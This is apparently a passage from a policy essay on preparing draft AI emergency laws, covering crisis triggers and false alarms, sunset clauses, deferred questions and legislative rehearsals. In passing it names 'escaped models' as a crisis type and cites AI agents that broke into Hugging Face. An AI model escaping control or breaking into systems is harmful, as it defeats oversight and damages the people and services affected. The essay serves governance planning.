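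Dividing the draft into modules is a sensible way to prepare for different crises. A common core could cover information, appeals and confidentiality, with separate modules for pathogens, escaped models and failures of critical services. But the modules have to work together. Six optional modules can be combined into 64 agreements, and drafters will not have checked most of them for gaps or contradictions. Whoever chooses the modules during the emergency also gets a lot of power, and a government that dislikes inspections can drop the inspection module without opposing the whole agreement.

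The condition that states fix the core in advance is the most difficult to meet, because disagreement about obligations is a large part of the present deadlock. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments could agree on a text without committing to adopt it, and postpone questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until the text enters into force. That would make early talks easier but leave the hardest questions for the week of the crisis, when negotiators have the least time.

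### Triggers and false alarms

A trigger lets legislators decide what justifies an emergency power before they know which company or country it will affect. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that such powers could include rapid demands for data and temporary limits on operations.

Even an accurate trigger can produce more false alarms than correct ones if real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency occurs once every ten years, and officials check the trigger every month. The trigger detects 90% of emergencies and goes off wrongly in 2% of the other months. Over ten years, officials can expect 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.4 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A stricter trigger would reduce that share but miss more emergencies.

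Public health has examples of both mistakes. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic, mainly because of how far the virus had spread. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that some European governments had signed. The disease was milder than those governments had feared, and they were left with millions of unused doses. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had the opposite problem. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A separate cash fund provided some money.

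Fixed conditions reduce arguments about whether an emergency has begun, but they can exclude an obvious emergency. Some AI treaty designs rely on expert judgement instead, which is more flexible but gives everyone a reason to fight over who the experts are. Making the response proportionate to the evidence helps. A weak signal could be enough to require a company to preserve its records and answer questions within a day, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Suspending a model that hospitals use should require much stronger evidence and a quick appeal.

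### Laws that expire

Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, when, by his calculation, most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead. Sunset clauses apply the same idea to ordinary laws. They should help with outdated terms because legislators have to review the law, but the review is often very brief.

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The act was meant to last six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, until it passed a permanent one. In the United States, President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every later president has renewed it each year.

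A sunset clause can also end a programme that nearly everyone wants to keep. Until July 2023, American officials inspected chemical plants to see whether terrorists could steal or misuse their chemicals. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors' authority expired. An AI inspectorate could lapse the same way. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, an agency that needed ten renewals would have about a 60% chance of surviving them all.

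Texas has had more success with expiry dates for its agencies, and its legislature has abolished or merged dozens of them since 1977. A commission with its own staff studies each agency before the deadline and proposes changes, and the staff probably matter more than the deadline.

### Questions left open on purpose

Drafters can also leave a question open if they don't understand it yet. Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg examined this in *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), mainly through constitutional clauses that leave a matter for later legislators to settle "by law". Postponing makes agreement easier and avoids locking in an early mistake, but later legislators may never act. Iraq's 2005 constitution provided for a second chamber of parliament but left its membership and powers to a later law, and twenty years later the chamber still did not exist.

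A draft can reduce this risk by setting a default. For instance, it could let the agency define "serious incident" but apply a temporary definition from the first day until the agency publishes its own. The temporary definition doesn't have to be very good, but companies must be able to follow it.

Postponing a question makes more sense when better information will answer it than when the answer depends on power. In two years people may know much more about which tests predict dangerous behaviour, but they won't have learned who should appoint the agency's director. If the draft leaves the appointment question open, the strongest side could settle it in a hurry, as happened in Nepal.

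### An interim body with agreed principles

South Africa combined a temporary arrangement with limits on what could replace it. In 1993, before the first election open to all races, parties negotiated an interim constitution that set 34 principles for the final one. An assembly elected in 1994 then had two years to write the final text, and the new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text followed the principles.

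The court refused the first version in September 1996. It found, among other faults, that parliament could too easily remove the Public Protector, who investigates official misconduct, and the Auditor-General, who checks public spending. The assembly strengthened their protection, and the court approved the revised text that December. An AI oversight body would need the same kind of protection, so this case is encouraging, because the protection came from a principle agreed before the election.

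Unlike many of the assemblies Elster studied, South Africa's could not ignore its instructions, because its text needed the court's approval and the main parties accepted the court's authority. This made the process less democratic, since negotiators whom most South Africans had never had a chance to elect restricted an elected assembly. The process also took three years, during which the country already had a working constitution.

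After an AI crisis, a legislature could create a temporary office and list a few principles for the permanent one, such as independent appeals and protection from dismissal. These principles would bind later legislators much less than South Africa's did, because one legislature usually cannot restrict the next by ordinary law. An independent commission could report publicly on whether the permanent bill followed the principles, but it could not stop the bill.

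### Preparing people instead of institutions

Building capacity first, which Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality", would avoid many of these problems. Governments would hire more experts than current rules require. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of company specialists whom officials could call in during an emergency, and secure channels for agencies to share what they learn. Most of this would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but they think the stakes justify the expense even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted.

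That argument supports drafting just as well, since writing a bill costs far less than employing a large staff. Their objection to early rules also applies mainly to enacting them, because a bad licensing law does no damage until somebody adopts it. The two approaches compete for a small number of qualified people more than for money.

People can adapt to a crisis in ways that a draft can't. In 2008, Treasury officials with a broad legal power changed their method of rescuing banks within weeks. But experts are specialised too, and an office of people who test models for biological dangers might be little help when an AI failure freezes payments between banks. They may also treat every crisis as one that calls for the tests they know how to run, much as Cohen and colleagues describe people looking for problems that fit the solutions they already have.

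Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that governments may abuse a greater ability to regulate. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract. They therefore do not propose a large expansion of emergency powers, although they accept that a real emergency might require quick action by the executive. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, want emergency powers that take effect automatically, with judicial limits and public scrutiny.

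This disagreement depends largely on how quickly one expects the courts to act. If they can stop misuse within days, a narrow emergency power is probably safer than having officials stretch an unsuitable law. But if they take a year, a government could use the power to ruin a company before losing the case. A power that exists only in a draft can't be misused in the meantime, but officials must wait for a vote when they need it.

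### Rehearse the draft, then revise it

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the results, and using outside experts to challenge officials' assumptions. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend scenario exercises for AI.

A draft law is easy to rehearse. The officials who would use it can work through an incident its drafters did not have in mind, along with a company's lawyer and somebody playing the judge. The officials have to name the clause that allows each action they want to take. An afternoon of this might have exposed the problem with the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing, which could have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

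Rehearsals are useful only if someone acts on their lessons. Britain held a large influenza exercise in 2016, but officials had not dealt with many of the problems it exposed when COVID-19 arrived. Each exercise on an AI draft should therefore end by naming a person to revise the text and setting a deadline.

Three years is also too long to wait between revisions of anything that depends on the price of AI. If costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall about 2,200-fold in that time. The draft's numbers probably need checking every six months and after any major incident, while clauses on appeals and appointments could go several years without much attention. If drafters keep those clauses in the main text and the numbers in a short annex, one or two people can do the regular check in a few days. Drafters should keep dated copies of old versions so that later readers can see which changes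 came from new evidence and which from objections.
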